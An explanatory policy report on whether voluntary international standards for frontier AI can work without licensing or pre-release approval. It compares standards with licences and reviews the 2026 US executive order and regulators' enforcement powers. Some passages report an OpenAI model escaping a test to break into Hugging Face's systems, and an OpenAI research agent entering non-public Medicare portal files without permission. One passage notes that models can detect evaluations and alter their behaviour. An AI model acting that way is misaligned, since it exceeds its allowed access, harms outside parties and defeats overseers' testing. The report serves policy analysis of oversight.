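# Can voluntary international AI standards work without licensing or pre-release approval?

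## The September 2026 proposal and the question it raises

In September 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, called for international standards for the most capable AI models and said these would not be licences. International AI standards are agreed technical documents that set out how companies and governments in different countries should measure, test, manage and report on advanced AI. They are binding only if a law, a contract or a promise makes them so, whereas a licence is an authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The proposal raises the question of whether standards can keep these models safe without giving any authority the power to refuse a release.

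The models in question are frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The few companies that train them are called frontier developers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote of a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Which models count as frontier changes as models improve, and lawmakers define the category differently. OpenAI's governance framework has to cover both "frontier models" as a California law defines them and the "general-purpose models with systemic risk" of the EU's AI Act.

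An AI safety institute is a national public body that tests advanced AI and develops testing methods. Some have "security" or another word in their names instead of "safety". The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on Monday 21 September 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was to brief the UN Security Council that Wednesday, and the White House expected Xi Jinping on Thursday. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that over the weekend the US Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice premier had discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that reached the level of a national security risk. Such notification requires some agreement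 on what an incident is and how serious it must be, which is one of the things OpenAI wanted to standardise.

OpenAI had been raising versions of the idea since at least February. In Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*, Lehane described a "nascent" network of safety institutes in democratic countries that might converge on a standard. A few hours earlier, Altman had asked for "something like the IAEA", the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear sites under treaty. In July Altman called for a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman's first proposal could apply pressure through inspections and his second through access to the technology, but the standards OpenAI described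 in September have no means of pressure of their own.

OpenAI gave three reasons for setting standards internationally. Countries are writing different rules for evaluating models and reporting on them, which makes the results hard to compare. No country can solve a collective action problem alone. And the expertise needed to build and judge frontier systems is unevenly spread. Standards would supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and baselines for how rigorous safeguards should be, according to the post, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI wanted the discussions to cover both closed models and open ones, which anyone can download and run.

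Much of the post concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI systems. OpenAI fears that this research could move too fast for the people overseeing it to understand the processes they are responsible for. It says that *fully autonomous* RSI, with AI systems developing one generation after another on their own, is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. OpenAI's own work is somewhere between ordinary use of AI in research and full autonomy. Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and its aim of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lehane declined to call the current stage RSI and instead called it evidence of the direction of travel. Anyone drafting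 a standard for "progress towards RSI" would have to decide at what point between ordinary use and full autonomy the term starts to apply.

The fullest account of what the standards might contain is that of Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. They would apply to frontier models, which the standard-setters would identify by capability benchmarks, that is, by scores on common tests. OpenAI then listed three areas:

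- Measurement of RSI-relevant progress, including how much autonomous research goes on inside an AI company.
- Human oversight, including which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review.
- Incidents: how to classify, track and report them, with common levels of severity.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the last of these would also include reporting thresholds and secure channels through which governments and critical infrastructure operators could warn each other of new vulnerabilities. An OpenAI official told Curi that the incident standards should cover events both in pre-deployment testing and in the real world. A recent incident at OpenAI involved both. In July, one of its models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, according to Exame's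 *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026). The model was still being tested, but the damage was to another company. OpenAI cited the episode as a preview of the risks but said that RSI had not directly caused it.

OpenAI wanted to run standard-setting through CAISI and national industry bodies, and to build on the safety institutes of Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. Many of the national institutes already meet in an International Network, launched in November 2024. Developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics would have a say, and the standards should favour no company, country or business model. According to C5N's *OpenAI pidió que Estados Unidos lidere un esfuerzo mundial por fijar estándares*, Altman added on X that the standards should help prevent a concentration of power and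 leave room for new companies and open-model companies to compete. An older route for such work is through the two big international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions that the company already sits on their AI subcommittee. Working through CAISI would instead put an American government office at the centre.

OpenAI openly wanted the United States to lead. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* reports its argument that the country is at the front of AI development and already has an influential place in the world's networks of finance, trade, defence and information. OpenAI believes that leading now would let the United States shape the global framework, and expects a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" to form around it otherwise. This argument is at least as much about American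 interests as about safety, and it may not persuade other countries. China is absent from the list of institutes. OpenAI welcomed the US-China dialogue, but Exame notes that when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, proposed a slower pace of development earlier that month, Chinese state media treated it as a disguised attempt to hold China back. A standard run through the US Commerce Department could well meet the same suspicion.

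### Three meanings of "without licensing"

In a passage quoted by Constantin, OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". It left national governments to "decide whether and how to incorporate these standards into their own legal systems".

The first sentence excludes more than one thing. Under a licence, a developer would need permission to carry on the activity at all. Mandatory pre-release review would oblige it to submit a model for examination, whatever followed from the result. An approval requirement would keep that particular model off the market until an authority said yes. OpenAI denied that the standards would be any of these. It did not write that no country should have them. "Without licensing" can therefore mean at least three things:

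(a) The international standard creates no licence, but any state may add one in its own law.

(b) States turn parts of the standard into binding duties, such as testing or reporting, but do not require a licence or approval.

(c) Nothing is binding at any level. Developers follow the standard because they choose to.

Suppose the standard set out how to measure how much of a laboratory's research runs without supervision, and the level at which people must step in. The same technical document could have different consequences depending on the law. If nothing is binding, a developer that ignores the measure risks embarrassment. If a state legally requires developers to measure and report the result, a developer that fails to do so breaks the law but may still release its model. If a state also makes release conditional on the result, an official can keep the model off the market.

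The post supports reading (a). The phrase "whether and how" leaves a government free to attach a licence to the standard or to do nothing with it. OpenAI's comparisons also support this reading. It cited aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards and keep their national authority, and national authorities license both airlines and banks.

OpenAI prefers (b), at least for the United States. Twelve days before the post, Lehane had written that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and that industry-led standards would complement mandatory federal safeguards without replacing them. The company's June 2026 policy blueprint is more specific. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, it gives CAISI a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models, with a role "not to approve or block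 deployments". This is hard to reconcile with the September sentence unless that sentence concerns only the international standards, because a company that rejected mandatory review everywhere would be unlikely to ask for mandatory evaluation at home. So a critic who attacks the proposal as pure self-regulation is attacking (c), which OpenAI does not recommend, though it could still happen in any country whose government decides to adopt nothing.

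In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks, but does not require, developers to take part in a government assessment of their models' cyber capabilities before release. Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* reported that OpenAI would take part. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former White House staffer who worked on the administration's AI strategy, argued that this voluntary programme was really a licensing regime. By his account, the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and asked for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to go only to a small set of American companies, and nobody, including officials, knew what a developer had to do to satisfy the regime. This is one commentator's reading of events, and his essay opens by disclaiming any link to OpenAI's views. If he is right, a government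 with enough leverage over a company can obtain something close to a licence without passing a law. That may be part of why OpenAI chose its words on approval so carefully.

### What it would take for the standards to work

A standard can succeed at one job and fail at another, so "work" needs splitting up as well. Four tests cover what OpenAI and its critics could reasonably want:

1. Adoption: frontier developers use common measures.
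2. Verification: people outside a company can check its claims.
3. Competition: developers keep costly safeguards when their competitors do not.
4. Stopping: somebody stops an unsafe model, including one from a developer that never signed up.

Adopting a standard takes more than signing it, because developers have to measure the same thing in the same way for their results to be usefully compared. When OpenAI later proposed shared limits on capability, it suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories.

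Verification is a separate matter from adopting a common measure. OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores, but outsiders cannot confirm them because they come from the company's internal code. They also cannot confirm its "research intern" milestone, which OpenAI announced by its own metrics. Even if every developer adopted a common measure and reported it faithfully, a government would still have to take their word for it. Verification requires giving someone with no stake in the answer enough access to find out if a claim is false.

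The competition test comes from a complaint by OpenAI. The company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and said it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI thinks common standards would let companies keep building more capable models without penalising those that take more precautions. That is plausible if every developer would hold back once it was sure the others would too. The test in this report is stricter because it considers what a careful developer does once it knows that a rival has dropped the safeguard and is gaining customers as a result.

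Stopping is the most demanding of the four. It is still a fair test for a technical standard, because Lehane had already listed "determining when and how development should slow or stop" among the aims of OpenAI's work on global standards. The post itself promises comparable evidence and better collective action, but not to halt anyone. Lehane also warned that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach today's frontier. Some of their developers will have made no commitments. Stopping one of them takes a person or body with the authority to say no and a way to enforce the refusal in the country concerned. With an open model, this has to happen before release, because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

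How much the standard must do depends on which meaning of "without licensing" applies. If a state has its own power to block a release, the standard only has to give officials a sound measurement to act on. But if nothing is binding, the standard and developers' goodwill have to pass all four tests alone.

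## How a technical standard differs from a licence

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". It provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for repeated use, to bring order to a field. HZN, Croatia's national standards body, reproduces the full definition. The Kitbag's *Who can write a standard?* traces the definition to the 1996 edition of ISO and IEC's shared vocabulary. The current edition, ISO/IEC (2004), passed its latest review in February 2026.

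The definition of a standard includes no duty to comply. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* explains that ISO and IEC have a broader term, "normative document", which covers standards, codes of practice and regulations. Regulations differ from the other two because an authority adopts them and makes them binding. According to ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010), governments set public policy and ISO standards may support it.

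By this definition, a document that CAISI and its partner institutes simply published would be guidance. It would become a standard only once the interested parties reached consensus and a recognised body approved the text. OpenAI's promise to give developers and academics a say requires less than this.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as ANSI for the United States and BSI for the United Kingdom. SC 42, a subcommittee of the information technology committee that ISO runs jointly with IEC, handles work on AI. National bodies appoint the experts who draft the standards, and many of those experts work for companies with a stake in the result. OpenAI has a seat on the subcommittee and can argue over the wording, but only the national bodies can vote.

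A new standard normally goes through six stages:

1. Proposal. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must support the project, and several must promise experts.
2. Working draft. A group of experts writes the first text.
3. Committee draft. National bodies comment, and the experts revise the text to answer them.
4. Enquiry. All national bodies get a draft and have twelve weeks to vote and comment.
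5. Approval. National bodies vote yes or no on a final draft. The committee can skip this stage if the enquiry produced no technical changes.
6. Publication.

The joint committee's standards need approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that cast a vote (ISO/IEC, 1994). Under the ISO/IEC procedures, consensus requires the committee to resolve substantial objections but does not require unanimity. One country can therefore slow a standard down but cannot veto it. China has a vote in SC 42 but is absent from OpenAI's list of institutes. Its absence could be one attraction of working through CAISI, although a standard without Chinese votes would have a weaker claim to be international.

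ISO's usual estimate is about three years from proposal to publication, and its faster tracks take 18 months or two years. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a committee that started work today on how to measure autonomous research would probably publish several generations after the models it had in mind. A standard can stay useful despite this if it fixes a method and leaves the test questions to a second document that is quicker to update. The drafters would then have to decide who controls that document, which would give the controller much of the influence.

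### Measurement, management and performance

Standards differ in what they ask for, and a company can comply fully with one kind while its product remains dangerous.

A measurement standard specifies how to measure something. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, covers how to assess the performance of machine learning systems that sort things into classes. Laboratories that follow it should be able to compare their results, but the standard doesn't set a score that a system must reach.

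A management standard concerns the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main example for AI. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct the faults it finds. The standard lists possible controls, and the organisation must justify which it applies and which it leaves out. The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two developers with very different tolerance for a model that can break into computer networks could both comply, if each documented its process and followed it.

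A performance standard sets a result that the product must achieve. Under the European standard for bicycle helmets, a laboratory drops the helmet onto an anvil at a fixed speed, and the helmet fails if the dummy head inside decelerates more sharply than the standard allows. This works because engineers have a fair idea of how deceleration relates to head injury. The relation between a model's score on a cyber benchmark and the damage it would do is much less settled, so a committee would find it much harder to agree on a pass mark for a frontier model.

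Most of the items OpenAI listed in September concern measurement and management: gauging progress towards recursive self-improvement, deciding when people must review automated research, and classifying incidents. Its "baselines" for the rigour of safeguards come closest to performance standards. A common measure may be enough for developers to adopt the same practice, but stopping an unsafe model also requires somebody to say what result is too dangerous.

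Checking whether anyone meets a standard, of any kind, is a separate activity called conformity assessment. The maker, a customer or an independent body can do it. When an independent body does the checking and issues a certificate, this is called certification. A certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 reads the organisation's records and interviews its staff to see whether the management system exists and works. The certificate does not establish that a particular model is safe.

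### Licences and approvals

A licence covers a whole activity, and the authority can refuse it, attach conditions or take it away. Pre-release approval applies to one model at a time. Aviation uses both kinds of control: an airline needs a certificate to operate, and each type of aircraft it flies needs an approved design. A government could likewise license companies to train frontier models and still require approval for each model before release.

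Testing before release is not approval unless a bad result can block the release.

| | Technical standard alone | Pre-release approval | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | An authority, for each model | An authority, for each company or activity |
| When | Whenever the developer chooses | Before that model's release | Before the activity starts, and at any later review |
| If nobody acts | The developer can release | The model stays unreleased | The activity stays unlawful |
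| Burden of proof | On whoever claims the model is unsafe | On the developer, to show that the model meets the test | On the applicant, to show that it is fit to carry on the activity |
| After a breach | Loss of reputation or of a certificate | Penalties, and removal of the model | Penalties, and suspension or loss of the licence |

The third and fourth rows matter most for frontier models. If the testing office is short of staff or its tests give no clear answer, a developer can still release its model under a voluntary standard, and the public bears the risk that the model is harmful. An approval rule would hold the model back, so the developer and its customers would bear the risk of losing a useful one. Evidence about the newest models is often inconclusive, so who has the burden of proof may decide more releases than the technical content of the test.

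### From self-declaration to licence

Several arrangements lie between a bare standard and a licence. In rough order of how much control an authority has, they are:

1. Self-declaration: the developer checks its own work and states that it complies.
2. Independent certification: an outside body checks, usually one that the developer has chosen and pays.
3. Notification: the developer must inform an authority, but needs no reply.
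4. Voluntary testing: an authority examines the model with the developer's consent, as CAISI does under agreements with companies.
5. Mandatory testing: the developer must submit the model, but may release it whatever the result.
6. Approval: a bad result, or no result, keeps the model off the market.
7. Licence: the developer needs permission for the activity itself and can lose it.

The order is a poor guide to how thorough the checking is. A skilled institute with a developer's full cooperation could learn more from a voluntary test than a weak one would from a compulsory test. Someone who cares more about obligation than scrutiny would swap notification and voluntary testing, because only notification is a legal duty. OpenAI's June blueprint amounts to mandatory testing, since it makes CAISI evaluation compulsory but includes no power to block release.

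One arrangement falls between mandatory testing and approval. A company that wants to try a new drug on people in the United States sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits 30 days. If the FDA does nothing, the trial can start. If the FDA sees a danger, it can put the trial on hold. A similar rule could suit frontier models, since an overworked regulator would not hold up every release. But a dangerous model could also be released because the regulator was too busy to stop it.

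### A kettle, a medicine and an aircraft

A manufacturer can normally sell an electric kettle in the European Union without an official approving it first. The maker tests the design, usually against a European standard based on an IEC one, keeps a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The law still requires the kettle to be safe, and the authorities can demand the file, test samples and order a recall. Self-declaration is tolerable because a faulty kettle harms one household at a time and the maker can recall the others. A frontier model whose files anyone can download can harm many people at once, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

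A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company must provide substantial evidence, normally from controlled trials, that the drug works, and show that it is safe for its intended use. The FDA aims to decide within about a year of a standard application, but the drug stays off the market if the agency misses that target. The FDA can also withdraw an approval when new evidence emerges. Published standards help with parts of the application, such as how to run a trial properly, but following them does not entitle the company to approval, because officials still weigh the particular drug's benefits against its risks.

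Aircraft regulation combines published standards with approval by an authority. Before an airliner can enter service in the United States, the manufacturer must show that its design meets published airworthiness standards, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate for it. One standard requires that everyone aboard an aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half the exits. The FAA wrote that requirement into law, but other standards come from industry. For flight software, the FAA accepts DO-178C, a document from the private standards group RTCA, as one way of showing compliance. DO-178C is voluntary, but for most manufacturers it is the practical route to a certificate.

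A licence usually contains technical standards rather than replacing them. The licensing authority also decides whether a design meets those standards, and it can act if the design later proves unsafe. When a design has a feature that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, as it did for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. The batteries still failed, and in January 2013 the FAA grounded the US fleet of 787s until Boeing had fixed them.

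Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, uses the same two industries to show how unusual AI is. Drug companies cannot approve their own drugs, he writes, and Boeing cannot certify its own planes. He adds that AI companies need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it will help create. The FAA does authorise some Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf, but it still issues the certificate itself. Regulators that lack expertise can rely on the companies they regulate for it, though this makes them somewhat less independent, and they would probably have to do so for frontier AI as well.

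### The executive order of June 2026

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is harder to classify. Tech Policy Press reported that, before the May draft, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", but both the draft and the final text exclude that approach.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, uses the classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Through the voluntary framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who would receive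 it early.

The access lasts for up to 30 days before the date a developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, so it can end well before the public launch. The rejected May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under the order's licensing clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section as authority for a licence, but the clause does not forbid a licence under another law, and a later clause preserves every department's existing legal powers. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought an agency was imposing a licence by other means could not rely on the order to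 sue.

On paper, this testing is voluntary. The developer decides whether to take part, and the order sets no penalty for declining. If nobody acts, the developer can release the model without having to prove anything. The benchmark is not a technical standard in ISO's sense either, because officials set it without a consensus of the interested parties and developers cannot use a threshold they have not seen. The agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate", but they do not have to.

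### The August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not reveal the contents, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so the White House chose to keep the framework text secret. Officials briefed invited companies on 4 August. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the text was still unpublished.

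Outsiders know about the framework mainly through people who attended or heard about the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risks. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version. This makes the findings more relevant to the public product but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

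OpenAI put its Astra model through the framework's review before release. Sam Altman called it a "productive process" in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), stressing that it was voluntary and adding, "But we of course did it." At the end of September, Google also gave the government early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, which it was withholding from the general public, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Neither article reports what the officials tested or found, or whether the company changed anything as a result.

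The secrecy drew complaints from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune (2026) reported. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind an evaluation would be public. Companies that were not briefed may also stay out because they know too little about what they would be joining, according to Semafor.

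### When a voluntary review becomes an approval

The argument that the government already approves models rests mostly on what happened between the order and the framework. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put both models under export controls. The directive barred access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, and complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

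The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the repeated policy changes and noted that the ban had also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

OpenAI received a request from the government, whereas Anthropic had received a directive. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, officials asked OpenAI to restrict the model to a small group of government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default". CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July.

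In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on GPT-5.6, a source said that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the Anthropic directive had already set the precedent that a frontier release needs the government's permission. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Law firms used milder language. Ropes & Gray (2026) described the executive order as "voluntary in form" but noted the substantial machinery it set up, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*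 suggested that taking part might become an industry norm. On this view, a company that depends on the government for contracts, export permission and goodwill will take a request as an instruction.

The White House has the stronger argument about the order itself, which gives no official the power to block a release. The directive came from export control law, concerned foreign access, and would have existed without the review framework. Anthropic was also free to refuse the earlier request to pause. A norm of cooperation is weaker than a rule because a company can break the norm and still sell its product legally.

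But the claim that companies alone make release decisions does not fit the Anthropic case. Anthropic refused, and within days it could no longer offer the models to anyone. The export controls were, strictly speaking, a licensing requirement for foreign access, but they ended domestic access too. OpenAI then received its request less than two weeks after seeing what happened to a competitor that refused. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much that weighed in its decision, and the company may have shared some of the security concerns, but a government that can make a credible threat seldom has to carry it out.

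The evidence is much thinner for the framework adopted in August. No public account shows officials delaying Astra or Argon, or asking for changes to either, and Google presented Argon's limited release as its own precaution. Meanwhile, the government has gained more ways to put pressure on AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several of them, and that a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to them. The review could therefore become an approval requirement in practice without any change to its text, but the record so far does not show that it has.

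The order would work poorly as a form of pre-release approval, because a frontier developer cannot see the threshold for its model and is guaranteed neither reasons nor an appeal. A drug company, by contrast, knows what kind of evidence the FDA wants, and an aircraft manufacturer can read the evacuation rule before it designs the cabin. The order also gives the public little certainty, because officials have less hold over foreign developers than over companies that depend on Washington, and the framework leaves out open models altogether. Under an agreed international measure, officials could still press a company to wait and cite a bad score when they did so, but the company and everyone else could check whether the score justified the request.

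## The enforcement powers a voluntary standard lacks

An official who learns from an agreed test that a model is dangerous still needs a way to act on the result. Eight legal powers matter for this. A legislature can give all of them to a licensing authority, and most of them to a regulator that issues no licences. A voluntary standard creates none of them, although a developer can agree to some of the same measures by contract.

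### Finding out what a company is doing

An authority that can compel access can test a model even if the developer dislikes the timing or fears the result. Without that power, testers work on the developer's terms. They may get too few days, or only the version with its public safeguards on, and the developer can end the arrangement if it dislikes their questions. The compulsory CAISI evaluation in OpenAI's June blueprint would meet part of this need, but it would take place "before public release", as quoted by longform.social, so it might not cover a model that staff use internally for months before the company plans to release it.

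Access to an AI model has limits even when the law guarantees it. Rost (2026) compared six existing ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. He notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and training logs does not solve this.

Officials with the power to compel documents and incident reports can obtain test results, logs and internal messages that a company would rather keep private. A voluntary standard can define what a good report contains, but the company decides whether to send one. If a developer reports nothing, officials cannot tell whether it had no incidents or kept quiet about them. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short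 leash* that he believed the Hugging Face break-in was unprecedented, but added, "I can't know for sure because reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary."

Inspectors can check whether a company's documents are true. The French company PIP held a European certificate for its quality system while it filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. Inspectors from the French regulator found the silicone in 2010, and the regulator stopped the sales. At a frontier developer, an inspector would want to see which models are running, what systems they can access, and whether the logs match what the company has reported. Much of the computing may happen in rented data centres, so the power to inspect would also have to cover the companies that own them.

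### Stopping a model and punishing a breach

OpenAI most clearly excluded the power to delay or stop a release from its proposal. That power gives testers time to finish and takes the decision away from a company that loses money while it waits. OpenAI has since suggested something similar. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds. But a developer can pass itself if it judges its own safeguards, and it can ignore a refusal from a voluntary body. OpenAI paused training and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but it can reverse such decisions at any time.

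Some regulators can order the withdrawal of a product already in use. The FDA can order recalls of medical devices that contain AI, require changes to their labels and withdraw their authorisation, and Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong partly because of these powers. Withdrawing a closed model is simple because the developer can switch off the service, as Anthropic did with two models in June. An order to withdraw an open model can only stop new downloads from the developer.

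Fines punish a breach and, if large enough, discourage the next one. Suppose skipping a safety test would earn a developer an extra $500 million, and the regulator catches one offender in five. The fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion for skipping the test to lose money on average. A standards body can collect only the penalties its members have agreed to pay, and few companies would agree to one that large.

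A government can also exclude a product from its market until the maker complies. This works even against foreign companies that officials cannot inspect, if those companies want to sell there. The European Commission has such powers over general-purpose models. A standards body can refuse to let a developer use its mark, but customers may still buy the model.

Last, a law binds companies that never agreed to it. OpenAI said in September that it would work with other frontier laboratories on "a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". Such an effort doesn't bind laboratories that stay out, and those that join can leave. But a country can do little to enforce its laws against a developer with no staff, assets or customers there.

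| Power | Standards body | Licensing authority | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel access to a model | No, the developer must consent | Yes | Before harm |
| Compel documents and incident reports | No, but it can define a good report | Yes | After one incident and before the next |
| Inspect premises and computing systems | Only by contract | Yes | Before harm, and in investigations |
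| Delay or stop a release | No | Yes | Before harm |
| Order a withdrawal | No, though a certifier can withdraw a certificate | Yes | After harm or a warning |
| Fine | Only penalties that members accept | Yes | After a breach, though the threat works earlier |
| Exclude a product from a market | No, but it can refuse its mark | Yes | Before and after |
| Bind those who never agreed | No | Yes, within its territory | Before and after |

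The third column describes what a legislature could grant. Many real authorities have less.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), whose timeline is based on almost 100 pages of correspondence that a minister tabled in parliament.

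OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, to say it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

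OpenAI emailed the Australian government 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days it had no record of the incident, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell Australia. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until nine days after the email. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

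A common reporting standard would have helped most with the delay in Canberra. It could have given OpenAI a named contact on duty and given Services Australia a severity level for deciding whom to alert. The secure channels in OpenAI's September proposal would serve this purpose.

A standard with a deadline could also have shortened the 29 days, if OpenAI had kept to it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Under that deadline, Australia would have heard by about 13 August. The 54 days before discovery are harder to shorten, because a deadline that starts at discovery gives developers no reason to discover incidents sooner. Only a requirement to monitor agents and review their logs promptly would have helped.

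A standard's definition of an incident also matters. A definition based on damage might have excluded the Medicare breach, since OpenAI found no sign that anyone's records were exposed and Albanese himself called the hack minor. The breach was worrying because an agent with an ordinary research task had entered a government system without permission. Australia's rapid review of the incident took account of this in its third recommendation, which covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents. The recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

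OpenAI reported the breach although no rule required it to, and Australia might otherwise never have found out. A legal duty to report would therefore matter most with a company that preferred to stay silent. It would make failing to report an offence, even for developers that had adopted no standard. With a power to demand documents, officials could also examine the logs themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's review.

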